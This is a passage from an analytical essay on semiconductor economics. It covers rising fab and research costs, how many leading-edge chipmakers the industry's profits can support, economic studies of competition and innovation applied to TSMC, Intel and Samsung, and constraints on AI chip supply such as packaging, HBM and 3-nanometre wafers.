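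The pause was short. The 1970s figure below comes from Brian Potter's *How to Build a $20 Billion Semiconductor Fab*, the 2025 figure from McKenzie, and the others from *Slowing Moore's Law*. None are adjusted for inflation.

| Year | Cost of an advanced fab |
|---|---|
| Early 1970s | $4 million |
| 1998 | $1.5 billion |
| 2004 | $2 billion |
| 2007 | $3 billion |
| 2010 | $5 billion |
| 2012 | more than $9.3 billion (TSMC's Fab 15) |
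| 2025 | $33 billion (TSMC's 2-nanometre factory) |

Over the whole period the cost rose about 8,000-fold. That is 13 doublings in 53 years, or one every four years, which matches Rock's law. But the cost doubled about every three years until 1998 and only about every six years since.

Part of the recent increase in fab costs comes from building larger factories. Bajarin's estimates remove this effect by assuming the same capacity at every node, and they also imply that costs double about every six years, based on the change from N5 in 2020 to N2 in 2025. If that pace continues, a leading-edge fab will cost $100 billion in about 2035.

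The industry's chip sales grew more slowly than the price of an advanced fab, from about $126 billion in 1998 to $628 billion in 2024. At the prices in the table, those sales would have paid for 84 advanced fabs in 1998 and only 19 in 2024.

A newcomer can't avoid these costs by building where wages are low. *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes a 2005 study by Brown and Linden, which found that labour made up about 16% of costs in American fabs using 200-millimetre wafers and less than 10% in newer ones using 300-millimetre wafers. Most of the money goes on equipment, which costs about the same everywhere. The most expensive machine cost around $50 million in 2012. The IET, a British engineering institution, now puts the price of one lithography scanner at about $200 million.

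Ross pointed out that a $100 billion fab would make sense as an investment if its transistors were cheap enough to undercut those from a $10 billion fab and somebody could raise the money. But the owner would have to keep it busy, so rising fab costs favour the company that already has the most orders.

### How much more research each doubling takes

A company has to develop a node before it can sell any wafers made on it, and the cost of that development has risen sharply. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

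They did not count people. They added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the average wage of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. They then calculated

research productivity = growth rate of transistor counts / effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" treats the growth rate of transistor density as a constant 35% a year, which is ln 2 / 2, the continuous rate for a doubling every two years. Since the number of researchers rose 18-fold while growth stayed the same, research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year, which halves it about every ten years.

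The result depends on which research counts as work on Moore's law. Companies like Samsung and IBM also study many other things, so Bloom and colleagues used patents to estimate how much of each company's research spending went to semiconductors. Their narrowest measure gives an increase by a factor of 8, and their broadest a factor of 26. For Intel alone the factor is 347, but that mostly reflects the company's own growth, since in 1971 it was a start-up with 0.4% of the industry's research spending. If the early data leave out companies that have since disappeared, the true increase is smaller, though such gaps probably don't explain all of it.

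The series ends in 2014, and density has grown more slowly since then. TSMC expects A14 to increase density by 20% in three years, a continuous rate of about 6% a year. Even if the industry does no more research now than it did in 2014, its research productivity by this measure has fallen by almost another factor of six. This comparison understates the industry's progress, because researchers now put more of their effort into saving power and connecting chips, which density doesn't measure.

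Fewer companies also share the bill. An 18-fold increase in the industry's total means a much larger increase for each company that remains.

### Do costs fall with time or with output?

Large producers have another advantage if making more chips teaches them to make chips more cheaply. The engineer Theodore Wright found this pattern in aircraft production in 1936. Economists call it an experience curve or Wright's law:

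cost = *A* × (cumulative output)^(−*w*)

Cumulative output is everything produced so far, and *w* measures how quickly producers learn. When researchers apply Moore's law to costs, they write it as

cost = *B* × e^(−*mt*)

where *t* is time and *m* is the rate at which cost falls. In this version, costs fall on schedule no matter how much anyone produces.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Moore's law, Wright's law and several others on 62 technologies, including memory chips, beer and aluminium. For each technology, they fitted each law to the data up to a past year, forecast the later costs and measured the error, repeating this for every possible starting year. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's was only slightly worse, mostly at long range. A law based on yearly output, which represents economies of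 scale, was slightly worse at short range. Both scale and experience therefore seem to lower costs.

The economist Devendra Sahal had already explained why Wright's law and Moore's law are so hard to tell apart. If cumulative output grows at a constant rate *g*, it is proportional to e^(*gt*). Putting that into Wright's law makes cost proportional to e^(−*wgt*), which is Moore's law with *m* = *wg*. Nagy and colleagues found that output had grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology they studied. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that forecasts from the two laws also tend to have the same errors.

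Moore's law and Wright's law make different predictions when demand suddenly changes. The cumulative output of hard disks, one of the technologies in the 2017 study, grew by about 84% a year, doubling every 1.1 years. With *w* at 0.91, Wright's law gives a fall in cost of 43% a year, and the actual fall was 45%. If output had doubled in two-thirds of the time, Wright's law would have predicted a fall of 56% a year, and if it had taken twice as long, only 24%. Moore's law would have predicted 45% in every case.

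If Wright's law holds, the rush to buy AI chips should make chips cheaper sooner, and the company with the most orders should benefit most. The extra demand should bring more chips but no faster progress if Moore's law holds instead.

Recent evidence from chip making is mixed. Companies clearly learn as they produce more at a given node. In October 2026, Hsiao reported a large saving on a node that Intel was still bringing up to full production (*Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*). But if Bajarin is right that cost per transistor is rising at the newest nodes, neither Moore's law nor Wright's law describes the step from one node to the next. Both predict falling costs, and demand has never been higher. Wright's law may describe learning at one node better than progress between nodes, since each new node makes some of the old experience useless.

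### How many firms can the profits support?

A simple model combines these costs. A company can stay at the leading edge only if its profits there cover the cost of keeping up, so

number of firms ≤ yearly profit pool / yearly fixed cost of keeping up

Nordqvist (2026), in *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, puts TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $46.7 billion. Its gross profit, which is revenue minus the cost of making the chips, was 66.4% of that, or about $31 billion. At that rate, its gross profit would be about $124 billion a year.

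TSMC planned to invest up to $64 billion in factories and equipment in 2026, according to 张's *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*. Its operating expenses, which include research, were NT$116 billion in the third quarter, or about $14.6 billion at an annual rate, so it spent no more than that on research.

| Yearly fixed cost | Yearly profit pool | Most firms |
|---|---|---|
| All of TSMC's investment and operating expenses: $79 billion | All of TSMC's gross profit: $124 billion | 1.6 |
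| One $33 billion fab every three years, plus operating expenses: $26 billion | All of TSMC's gross profit: $124 billion | 4.8 |
| One $33 billion fab every three years, plus operating expenses: $26 billion | Gross profit from N3 and N2 only: $51 billion | 2.0 |

The estimate of 1.6 is too low. TSMC has about 20 fabs under construction or being fitted out, compared with its usual four or five, and a rival could keep up without building so many. One new fab per node is closer to the minimum. Intel's spending supports this lower figure for fixed cost. According to its July accounts (Intel, 2026), Intel was spending about $29 billion a year on research and investment, although some of that research goes into designing processors.

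The estimate of 4.8 companies is too high because it includes profits from older nodes, which a company could earn without developing new ones. TSMC's leading-edge nodes, N3 and N2, brought in 41% of its wafer revenue. If they were as profitable as its other nodes, the leading-edge profit pool was about $51 billion, enough for two companies.

Even that assumes the companies would share the profits equally and that competition would not reduce them, but TSMC takes most of the profits, and a strong rival would force prices down. On the other hand, gross profit already accounts for depreciation of existing factories, so the calculation counts some of their cost twice. The model can explain why there are not ten companies at the leading edge, but it can't show whether there should be two or four.

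AI demand is making room for more leading-edge chipmakers. TSMC's revenue in dollars grew 41% in a year, while the cost of a fab, if it doubles every six years, rises about 12% a year. If profits keep growing faster than fixed costs, the market could eventually support another company. But a newcomer would need years to build a fab and develop a node, and would have to pay for both before knowing whether the boom would last.

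### TSMC, Samsung and Intel

A company that loses money on leading-edge chips can keep making them if another business or a government covers its losses. Every leading-edge chipmaker except TSMC relies on one or the other.

| Company | Most advanced node in production | Next step | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | N2 | A14 in 2028 | Foundry customers |
| Samsung | SF2 | 1.4-nanometre node in 2029 | Memory chips and other products |
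| Intel | 18A | 14A in 2028 | Its own processors, US government |
| Rapidus | None | 2-nanometre node in 2027 | Japanese government |
| SMIC | Between 7 and 5 nanometres | Denser chips without EUV | Older nodes, Chinese government |

TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips by the usual estimate, although the share depends on which nodes count as advanced. It keeps moving to new nodes despite this lead. N2 already brought in 8% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, while Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes a fall in gross margin to the same node. New nodes are less profitable at first because fewer of the chips work and the machines are new. TSMC can easily afford this because its gross margin is still above 66%.

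Samsung has the technology but has had trouble winning customers. Its profits from memory let it keep investing anyway. In 2025, Tesla agreed to buy $16.5 billion of processors from Samsung's new factory in Texas. Memory also brings work to Samsung's other factories. According to Chang (2026), in *Insight*, orders connected with HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, are filling the company's 4-nanometre lines. Each HBM4 stack needs a logic chip at the bottom, which Samsung can make itself.

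In July 2025 Intel warned in a financial filing that it might "pause or discontinue" 14A, the node after 18A, unless it found a large outside customer. Van Gerven (2025) noted in *And then there were two?* how few companies would then be left making leading-edge chips. On 10 July 2026 Chang relayed an analyst's view that 14A would slip beyond 2030, but two weeks later Intel said that volume production would start in 2028, as Shilov (2026) reported in *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028*.

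Intel has since taken steps that fit its 2028 date. In October it released version 0.9 of the 14A design kit, whose rules it had checked against real test chips (Killian, *Intel 14A Chip Process Advances Toward Production With PDK 0.9*, 2026). In early December Intel's managers said the final kit would follow soon and trial production of Intel's own chips would begin in 2027 (凤凰网, *英特尔14A制程计划公布*, 2026). Intel's statements are newer and more detailed than the analyst's forecast, so 2028 is the better date to use, though it could still slip, as Intel's nodes did after 2014.

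Intel has begun to find the customers it needed. 凤凰网 reports that Tesla will use 14A for its Terafab chip project. In November 2026 Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, announced what he called the first customer for 18A. Stan (2026), in *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*, adds that the unnamed company will use an improved version, 18A-P, and that the Japanese chip designer Socionext had already said in August that it would use 18A-P too.

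Outside orders for Intel's foundry division are still small. The division had revenue of $5.8 billion in the second quarter, but Intel subtracted $5.5 billion of sales between its own divisions from its company-wide total. Foundry revenue rose to $6.7 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026), but the division still lost $1.9 billion. Intel's processor business pays for these losses.

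The US government also became a large shareholder in Intel in August 2025, when it took about 10% of the company for $8.9 billion, using subsidies it had already awarded. Intel holds some of the shares in escrow until it has done certain work for the government. A rise in the value of those escrowed shares led to an accounting charge of $13.6 billion in the first half of 2026, which made up most of Intel's $15.1 billion net loss. The charge was separate from any losses at the factories. The government's stake gives it a reason to keep Intel at the leading edge even if the industry's profits are too small to support three firms there.

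### Rapidus, SMIC and Terafab

Japan is trying to create a fourth leading-edge manufacturer. Rapidus, founded in 2022, licensed 2-nanometre technology from IBM, made its first working test transistors in 2025 and aims to start volume production in 2027. By 2025 the Japanese government had promised it about ¥1.7 trillion (roughly $12 billion). That is less than half of one year's fixed cost in the model above, so Rapidus will need much more money, and it has no income from older nodes or other products. It hopes to win customers by delivering small orders faster, which would let it survive with a small share of the market but would add little to the world's supply.

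SMIC, China's largest foundry, has customers and state support but can't buy EUV machines, because the Dutch government does not allow ASML to export them to China. It relies on older machines and repeated exposures. TechInsights found a 7-nanometre SMIC processor in a Huawei phone in 2023 and a somewhat denser one in 2025, which still fell short of TSMC's 5-nanometre node from 2020. The extra exposures make SMIC's chips more expensive, which matters less to a government that wants a domestic supply than it would to an ordinary investor.

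Tesla's Terafab is the most prominent newcomer, and its choice of Intel's 14A process shows how hard it is to start from nothing. Tesla can provide money and chip orders, but Intel has spent years developing the process. Terafab could therefore add to the volume of advanced chips without adding another company that develops its own nodes.

### ASML and Zeiss

Intel, TSMC and Samsung, the only manufacturers at the leading edge, all depend on ASML for their EUV machines. Nikon and Canon, ASML's Japanese rivals in older kinds of lithography, never brought an EUV machine to market. The technology took decades to develop and had very few potential buyers, so ASML's customers helped to pay for it. In 2012 the three chipmakers agreed to contribute about €1.4 billion to ASML's research and to buy 23% of its shares.

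The profit-pool model applies to ASML too. A second supplier would have to repeat the research and then share the few customers with a company that had years of experience. Chip makers would like a choice of supplier, but none has been willing to pay for a second one.

ASML itself depends on a single supplier, the German company Zeiss, for the mirrors that steer the EUV light. No other company can make them to the same precision. ASML bought 24.9% of Zeiss's chip-optics business in 2017 for €1 billion, partly to pay for the larger mirrors in High-NA machines. Intel reported in July 2026 that it was using those machines in high-volume production of some of its laptop processors, ahead of their planned use in 14A.

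ASML sells to any company that can pay and that governments allow it to supply, so its monopoly doesn't keep new chip makers out. Rapidus, for example, has its machines. But ASML's output limits how fast the industry as a whole can expand, and a serious problem at ASML or Zeiss would affect all the manufacturers. China has the strongest reason to develop an alternative. Its engineers had built a prototype EUV machine by 2025, but the machine had not yet produced a working chip.

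## Do a few firms improve chips as fast as many?

TSMC, Samsung and Intel are enough for the pace of improvement if adding a fourth company would barely speed it up and losing one would barely slow it down. The pace is how fast the best process on sale improves, whoever sells it. It depends on how hard each company tries and on the chance that at least one succeeds. Economists have argued since the 1940s about how competition affects effort. Their estimates for the industries most like chip manufacturing differ on whether a monopoly helps or hurts, but the effect is small in all of them. The number of companies has a much larger effect on the chance that at least one succeeds.

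### Arrow, Schumpeter and the reward for innovating

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from innovating than a newcomer would. For example, a company might make $10 billion a year in profit from its current chips and $12 billion from better ones. If nobody can challenge it, the better chips add only $2 billion a year, because most of the profit from them replaces profit the company already had. A newcomer that took the whole market with the same chips would gain all $12 billion. Griffith and Van Reenen call this the replacement effect in their 2021 review of the research, *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*.

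A dominant company can have the strongest incentive of anyone to develop better chips, as long as it thinks somebody could catch up. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument in 1982. Suppose the better chips aren't good enough to drive out the old ones, so a newcomer who developed them would earn $5 billion and leave the old company with $3 billion. If the old company develops them first, it keeps $12 billion instead of $3 billion. That is a gain of $9 billion, compared with only $5 billion for the newcomer. The old company gains more because two competitors usually earn less between them than one monopolist.

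In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), Joseph Schumpeter defended large companies on other grounds. He argued that a few enormous profits attract investors to untried methods. About half of American corporations in the prosperous 1920s earned nothing or too little to justify the investment, yet people kept investing because some companies did spectacularly well. He also rejected the idea that big companies hold back improvements to protect their existing factories. The money for a factory has already been spent, so an owner who wants the most profit will adopt any method expected to bring in more future income for the same future cost.

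Schumpeter's example was the American car industry, where most of the many manufacturers had disappeared by 1925 and three companies ended up with over 80% of sales. The three avoided the more aggressive forms of competition with each other but kept improving their cars, because new competitors would have entered if they hadn't. Leading-edge chip making also has three companies, but a newcomer would need tens of billions of dollars and many years to catch up, so the pressure Schumpeter expected from outsiders has to come mostly from the existing companies.

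There is historical evidence on both sides. Griffith and Van Reenen cite one study in which innovation rose substantially after the US government broke up the telephone company AT&T. In another, American companies in illegal cartels innovated more while the cartels lasted, apparently because they had more money to spend on research.

### The inverted U

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, looked for the balance between these effects in data on 311 British companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They counted patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. They measured competition as *c*, which is one minus the average profit margin in the industry. Their preferred curve was

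patents ∝ exp(387.5*c* − 204.6*c*²)

The curve rises and then falls, a shape economists call an inverted U. It peaks at *c* = 387.5 / (2 × 204.6) = 0.947, a profit margin of about 5%. An industry whose margin rose from that level to 13% would produce about 70% fewer patents. Because successful innovation can itself raise margins, Aghion and colleagues also estimated the curve using changes in competition caused by government policy, such as privatisations and the European single market, and got much the same result.

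They explain the shape by how evenly matched the companies are. Two companies with equally good technology earn little when competition is fierce, so each has a strong reason to pull ahead. A company that is behind has less reason to catch up, because it would still earn little once it did. As competition gets fiercer, more industries end up with one company ahead and another with little reason to catch up, and innovation falls.

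Other researchers have found patterns other than an inverted U. According to Griffith and Van Reenen, one study of American data found that competition reduced innovation, and another found that it increased patenting before 1982 and had no effect afterwards. They judge that the inverted U has held up reasonably well and that competition helps more often than it hurts. Their judgement is not fully independent, because Rachel Griffith was one of the economists who proposed the inverted U.

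We can't place TSMC on the curve using the British data, because TSMC's operating margin is nearly 60% and the published curve covers margins only up to about 13%. The formula predicts practically no patents at a margin of 50%, yet TSMC keeps introducing new nodes.

The explanation applies better than the formula does. In September 2026 Intel said it expected its 14A node to perform within 5% of TSMC's A14 (Shilov, 2026, *Intel expects 14A to be 'within 5%' the performance of TSMC's A14*). If Intel is right, the two companies are close enough in technology for TSMC to worry about losing its lead, even though it has nearly all the customers. Intel, the laggard, would have to spend heavily for the chance to compete on price with a richer company, which is one reason the US government's support matters.

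### Would Intel have done better without AMD?

Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, studied the processors in personal computers from 1993 to 2004, when Intel and AMD sold 95% of them. To estimate how Intel would have behaved without AMD, they built a model in which each company sets its prices and research spending every quarter, and buyers decide whether to upgrade now or wait for something better and cheaper. Spending more on research raises a company's chance of improving its processor's quality by one step. They adjusted the model until its prices, market shares and rates of improvement resembled the real ones, then removed AMD from it.

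| Who makes the processors | Research spending per quarter | Steps of improvement per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | $830 million | 0.599 |
| Intel alone | $1,672 million | 0.624 |
| A planner seeking the greatest total benefit | $6,672 million | 0.869 |

Intel alone would have spent twice as much as the two companies together and improved its processors 4.2% faster. Processor speed was doubling about every 21 months, so the gain would have cut the doubling time by less than a month. But prices would have been 50% higher, and buyers would have lost about $12 billion a year, coincidentally also 4.2% of the benefit they got from processors.

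Without AMD, Intel would have kept innovating because it would still have had to compete with the processors it had already sold. Processors hardly wear out, and 82% of PCs bought in 2004 replaced older ones. A monopolist has to offer those buyers something clearly better than what they own, and with no rival it can charge more for the improvement. When Goettler and Gordon had the companies in their model ignore how today's prices affect later upgrades, the result reversed, and Intel and AMD together innovated more than Intel alone.

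The result also reverses if the number of first-time buyers, who have no old processor to fall back on, grows rapidly, or if buyers care a lot about quality and little about price. AI chips meet both conditions. By Epoch AI's estimate, the peak computing power of the world's AI chips grew by a factor of 2.6 in the year to late 2026. Even if operators had scrapped a fifth of their old capacity, replacements would have made up only 0.2 / 1.8, or 11%, of what they bought. Operators also paid about four times what the chips cost to produce. If the model holds for AI chips, a second company now speeds up progress.

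In the model, innovation also depends on whether a laggard can learn from the leader. Intel and AMD licensed each other's technology, which kept either from falling too far behind. Goettler and Gordon simulated two equal Intels with and without this kind of learning. Without it, one company eventually gave up, the other cut its research because it no longer felt threatened, and innovation fell by 13%. With about 40% of the real amount of learning, the two companies innovated 11% faster than a monopolist. Foundries don't share their processes in this way, but they buy machines from the same suppliers, and some of what those suppliers learn with one customer ends up in equipment that the others can buy.

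The study is a limited guide to foundries because Goettler and Gordon measured the speed of finished processors, which improved through better design as well as better manufacturing. TSMC's customers design their own chips, so competition among Nvidia, AMD and Google can keep chips improving even if manufacturing is a monopoly.

### Mergers among hard-drive makers

Hard disk drives are a useful comparison because the number of manufacturers fell from about a dozen to three in twenty years, mainly because they bought each other. Igami and Uetake (2020), in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, modelled the industry from 1996 to 2016. In the model, companies take turns at random to innovate, buy a rival, leave the industry or carry on as before. Igami and Uetake estimated the cost of each choice from the companies' actual decisions, then simulated the industry's history under different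 merger rules. A 2019 presentation of the study gives the number of innovations under each rule.

| Fewest companies that mergers may leave | Innovations | Compared with the three-company rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5 | −6.8% |
| 2 | 47.8 | −1.9% |
| 3 | 48.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 49.4 | +1.3% |
| 5 | 49.9 | +2.4% |
| 6 | 50.5 | +3.5% |

A minimum of three companies roughly matches what American regulators allowed in practice. Igami and Uetake conclude that stricter rules would have helped a little, and that mergers leaving only one or two companies do real harm, partly by raising prices. They explain in the LSE Business Review that the incentive to innovate rises with the number of competitors but levels off beyond four or five, because a strong company doesn't care whether its thirteenth rival survives and a weak one expects to quit anyway.

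The table probably understates the harm of a lasting monopoly, because the rules only made a difference late in the simulation. The simulated industry had plenty of competitors for many years, so it averaged 5.8 companies even under the loosest rule, compared with 6.2 under the three-company rule.

Evidence from hard drives and processors conflicts on how monopoly affects innovation, and the way people buy them explains much of the conflict. People replaced their PCs when they wanted a faster processor or new software, and the new PC came with a new drive. Drive makers therefore had little need to outdo their own old products, which makes Arrow's replacement effect stronger. TSMC is more like a drive maker in this respect, because phone and server companies decide when a new product is worth making, and every new chip needs new silicon whether or not the manufacturing process has improved.

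But drive makers had more reason to fear each other than chipmakers did. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) notes that leadership in hard drives changed hands several times in forty years, while Intel dominated microprocessors for almost fifty. Companies also left the two industries differently. A drive maker that bought a rival could put the rival's engineers to work on the next generation of drives, whereas GlobalFoundries stopped competing at the leading edge when it gave up its 7-nanometre node.

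### What happened when Intel missed a generation

Both studies assume that research pays off fairly smoothly, but in chip manufacturing even the leading company can get stuck for years. Intel planned to introduce its 10-nanometre node in 2016. In 2015 it moved the date to 2017, and in 2018 it postponed volume production again, to 2019.

Intel had tried to make its transistors 2.7 times as dense in a single generation. EUV machines were not yet ready for production, so its engineers had to make the finest patterns through many extra steps, and too few of the chips worked. TSMC also lacked production-ready EUV machines, but it increased density in smaller increments, moving from 10 nanometres in 2017 to 7 nanometres in 2018. Its 7-nanometre node was about as dense as the one Intel was still struggling with. Apple used TSMC's node in phones in 2018, and AMD used it in server processors in 2019.

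Progress at the frontier hardly slowed as the number of leading firms fell. Transistor density rose sixfold between Apple's A8 in 2014 and its M1 in 2020, both made by TSMC. It doubled every 2.3 years, slightly faster than the average since 1971. Intel's density rose 2.7-fold from 2014 to 2019, doubling every 3.5 years. If Intel had been the only company at the leading edge, the frontier would have moved at that pace.

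Intel's delay looks more like a bad bet than a lack of effort. It had little competition in server processors, where AMD's share had fallen to around 1% by then, but it was still spending more than $12 billion a year on research. A company that was avoiding difficult work would not have aimed for a 2.7-fold gain. A second company helped because it had bet on a different approach.

When Intel got stuck, TSMC was already close behind, and Apple and other phone-chip companies were paying for TSMC's next nodes. Intel is a weaker backup for TSMC today than TSMC was for Intel then. Intel has said 14A will be about 1.3 times as dense as 18A, which would only bring it level with TSMC's N2. If TSMC failed to deliver A14, customers could turn to Intel for similar speed, but density would not advance until one of the two companies delivered a denser node.

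### How much protection does a second company give?

Suppose each company has a 25% chance of badly missing any given generation. Intel's record is a rough guide here. Of its eight nodes from 90 nanometres to 7, two came years late. If the companies' failures are independent, the chance that all *n* of them miss the same generation is 0.25ⁿ, and the chance that this happens at least once in five generations is

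1 − (1 − 0.25ⁿ)⁵

With one company, this risk is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. A second company lowers it by 48 percentage points, to 28%, and a third lowers it by another 20 points, to 8%.

The companies aren't independent, because they all need EUV machines from ASML and mirrors from Zeiss. Suppose that in each generation there is a 5% chance of a problem that stops everybody, such as a new machine that doesn't work well enough. To keep each company's total risk at 25%, its own risk in the remaining cases has to be (0.25 − 0.05) / 0.95, or about 21%. The chance that all of them miss a given generation is then

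0.05 + 0.95 × 0.21ⁿ

| Companies | Risk over five generations if failures are independent | Risk with a 5% shared problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 76% |
| 2 | 28% | 38% |
| 3 | 8% | 26% |
| Very many | close to 0 | 23% |

If a shared problem causes only a fifth of each company's failures, the risk for an industry of three companies more than triples, and adding companies can't bring it below 23%. A second supplier of EUV machines would then reduce the risk more than a fourth chip maker would.

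The 5% is only an illustration, but shared delays do happen. EUV machines arrived years late for everyone, and TSMC and Intel fared differently only because chip makers could still make the next node without them. Chip makers have less choice now that every leading-edge process uses EUV. High-NA machines may bring back some variety, since Intel is adopting them sooner than TSMC. If they disappoint, TSMC can continue with its older machines, and if those reach their limit early, Intel will have experience with the new ones.

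One failure can also lead to another. Intel's long delays at 10 and 7 nanometres came one after the other because engineers still fixing one node can't give their full attention to the next. A company that falls behind may therefore be unable to serve as a backup for most of a decade.

### What keeps TSMC moving

Customers have the most direct influence on TSMC, because a few of them buy much of its output and would all like an alternative. TechSpot's *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia, and Qualcomm* (2026) lists eight companies that were reportedly evaluating Intel's 14A process in September. Shilov (2026) reported in *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals* that in December some large customers were considering buying shares in Intel or paying in advance to secure future production. A prepayment is a much stronger sign of commitment than an evaluation,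 which costs little and doesn't oblige a customer to buy anything, because a customer who pays early has a reason to help the second supplier succeed.

These customers seem to want secure supply more than faster improvement. When Intel's chief executive announced the first outside customer for 18A, he stressed resilient supply, according to Rojas (2026) in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*. Their money still supports the pace of improvement, because it pays for a rival's next node. But Intel can threaten TSMC's sales only if it has the factories to make the chips. It cancelled fabs in three countries and then ran short of capacity, as James (2026) describes in *Intel's fab roadmap examined*.

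State support makes the threat from TSMC's rivals last longer. A dominant company can normally wait for its rivals to run out of money, or cut prices until they do. TSMC can't count on that with Intel, Rapidus or SMIC, because the American, Japanese and Chinese governments want domestic production whether or not it is profitable. Rapidus and SMIC are too small or too far behind to set the pace this decade, so for now the pressure comes from Intel and Samsung.

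TSMC also competes with its own older nodes. Nvidia makes Rubin at 3 nanometres and gets large gains from design, so TSMC has to give it a good reason to pay more for N2 or A14. Goettler and Gordon found that this kind of competition with past products was very important for Intel. The pressure on TSMC is weak now because demand for AI chips is so strong that customers want both old and new nodes. It would get stronger if the boom ended, although TSMC would then have less money for research.

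Physical limits and rising costs, which TSMC, Intel and Samsung all face, explain the shrinking density gains better than a lack of competition does. If TSMC were slowing down because it had too little competition, its rivals should be catching up, since they have strong reasons to move fast. But Intel and Samsung remain well behind in density, and Samsung has delayed its next node by two years. TSMC is also investing far more than it needs to keep its existing factories running.

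Market power is easier to see in prices. Goettler and Gordon's monopolist charged 50% more. If losing its rivals let TSMC raise its prices by half, and manufacturing makes up a quarter of what buyers pay for an AI chip, the chip would cost up to 12.5% more. With price-performance growing at its recent rate of 49% a year, that would be a one-time loss of about three and a half months of progress. If Nvidia kept its percentage margin and raised its own price by half as well, the loss would be about a year.

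### One, two or three companies

Delays to a whole generation would cost more than that. TSMC's current step from N2 to A14 takes about three years, so five such generations would take 15 years if nothing went wrong. Suppose that each time every company misses, the industry loses three years, as Intel did at 10 nanometres. With the 5% shared problem, the average delays are:

| Companies able to lead | Average delay over five generations | Effect on the pace |
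|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 years | 6% slower |
| 2 | 1.4 years | 8% slower |
| 1 | 3.8 years | 20% slower |

Going from three companies to two would delay progress by about half a year. In the hard-drive model, that step also reduces effort by only about 2%. Two strong companies would therefore keep up nearly the same pace as three. Going from two to one would delay progress by more than another two years, and a monopolist might also try less hard. Even if Goettler and Gordon's 4.2% gain applied to chip manufacturing, it would save only about seven months over those 15 years.

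These figures include only companies that could take over the lead within a generation. The industry has close to two such companies on speed and power but closer to one on density, so a serious failure at TSMC would probably hold density back for several years.

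## Can the existing factories make enough AI chips?

Even if chips keep improving, the few companies that make them may not be able to make enough. The computing power that AI developers can buy in a year depends on both volume and improvement:

computing power sold = wafers processed × working chips per wafer × speed per chip

If factories can't process more wafers, total computing power grows only as fast as the chips get better. Companies can also raise it by building more factories, even if chips stop getting better. Usually the number of chips and their performance change at once. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second, and Epoch AI estimates that their combined computing power doubled. On a logarithmic scale, the larger number of chips accounts for 72% of that growth (ln 1.65 / ln 2 ≈ 0.50 / 0.69)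 and better chips for the other 28%.

The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, according to Epoch AI, as buyers rushed to get Nvidia's H100. Some of the largest buyers are increasing their spending on computing faster than 2.5-fold a year, with Anthropic's growing fourfold and OpenAI's threefold.

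### Packaging and memory in 2025

TSMC joins AI processors to their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with a packaging method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's 2025 supply of advanced logic wafers, HBM and CoWoS packaging went to the four largest designers of AI chips: Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon.

| Component | World supply | Basis of the supply estimate | Share used by the four designers |
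|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers, 3 to 5 nanometres | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | TSMC's revenue divided by wafer prices, scaled up for other makers | about 12% |
| HBM | $31.6 billion | Micron's estimates of the market | over 90% |
| CoWoS packaging | 580,000–625,000 wafers | Analysts' estimates of monthly capacity | over 90% |

To estimate demand, Epoch divided the designers' revenue by average prices to get the number of chips sold, then added Nvidia's and AMD's unsold stock. It used each chip's size, yield and memory to work out how many wafers and how much HBM those chips needed. Because fabs make the logic about 16 weeks before a chip ships, Epoch compared the 2025 chips with wafers made from September 2024 to August 2025. It used an eight-week lag for packaging and HBM.

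Several of these inputs, including yields and wafer prices, are guesses, so Epoch AI ran 10,000 simulations that varied each one within a plausible range. *AI Chip Components* checks the results against world production. In about 5% of the simulations, the four designers used more HBM than the world produced, which is impossible, but this almost never happened for CoWoS. The yearly totals also agree with several analysts' estimates, though the quarterly figures are less reliable.

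Epoch concludes that packaging and HBM were the main limits on AI chip production in 2025. The shares alone don't prove this, because few products other than AI chips use HBM or CoWoS, so AI designers would take most of the supply even if it were plentiful. The shares are better evidence of where extra supply could come from. AI designers could get more logic wafers by outbidding phone and laptop makers, who were using most of the other 88%, but getting more packaging would require building new capacity.

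TSMC expanded its capacity for CoWoS, its advanced packaging process, nearly fivefold, from between 13,000 and 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to between 65,000 and 75,000 at the end of 2025, according to the estimates Epoch uses. Packaging is much simpler than making the chips, and other companies can do some of it.

### 3-nanometre wafers and memory in 2026

By March 2026 the shortage had moved to logic wafers. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimated that AI would take just under 60% of the output of TSMC's N3 nodes in 2026 and 86% in 2027. The estimates come from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells such estimates to investors and chip companies and keeps most of its models private. They are higher than Epoch's 12% partly because the two firms counted different things. Epoch included 5-nanometre wafers as well but counted only AI processors, while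 SemiAnalysis also counted the ordinary processors and network chips that go into AI servers.

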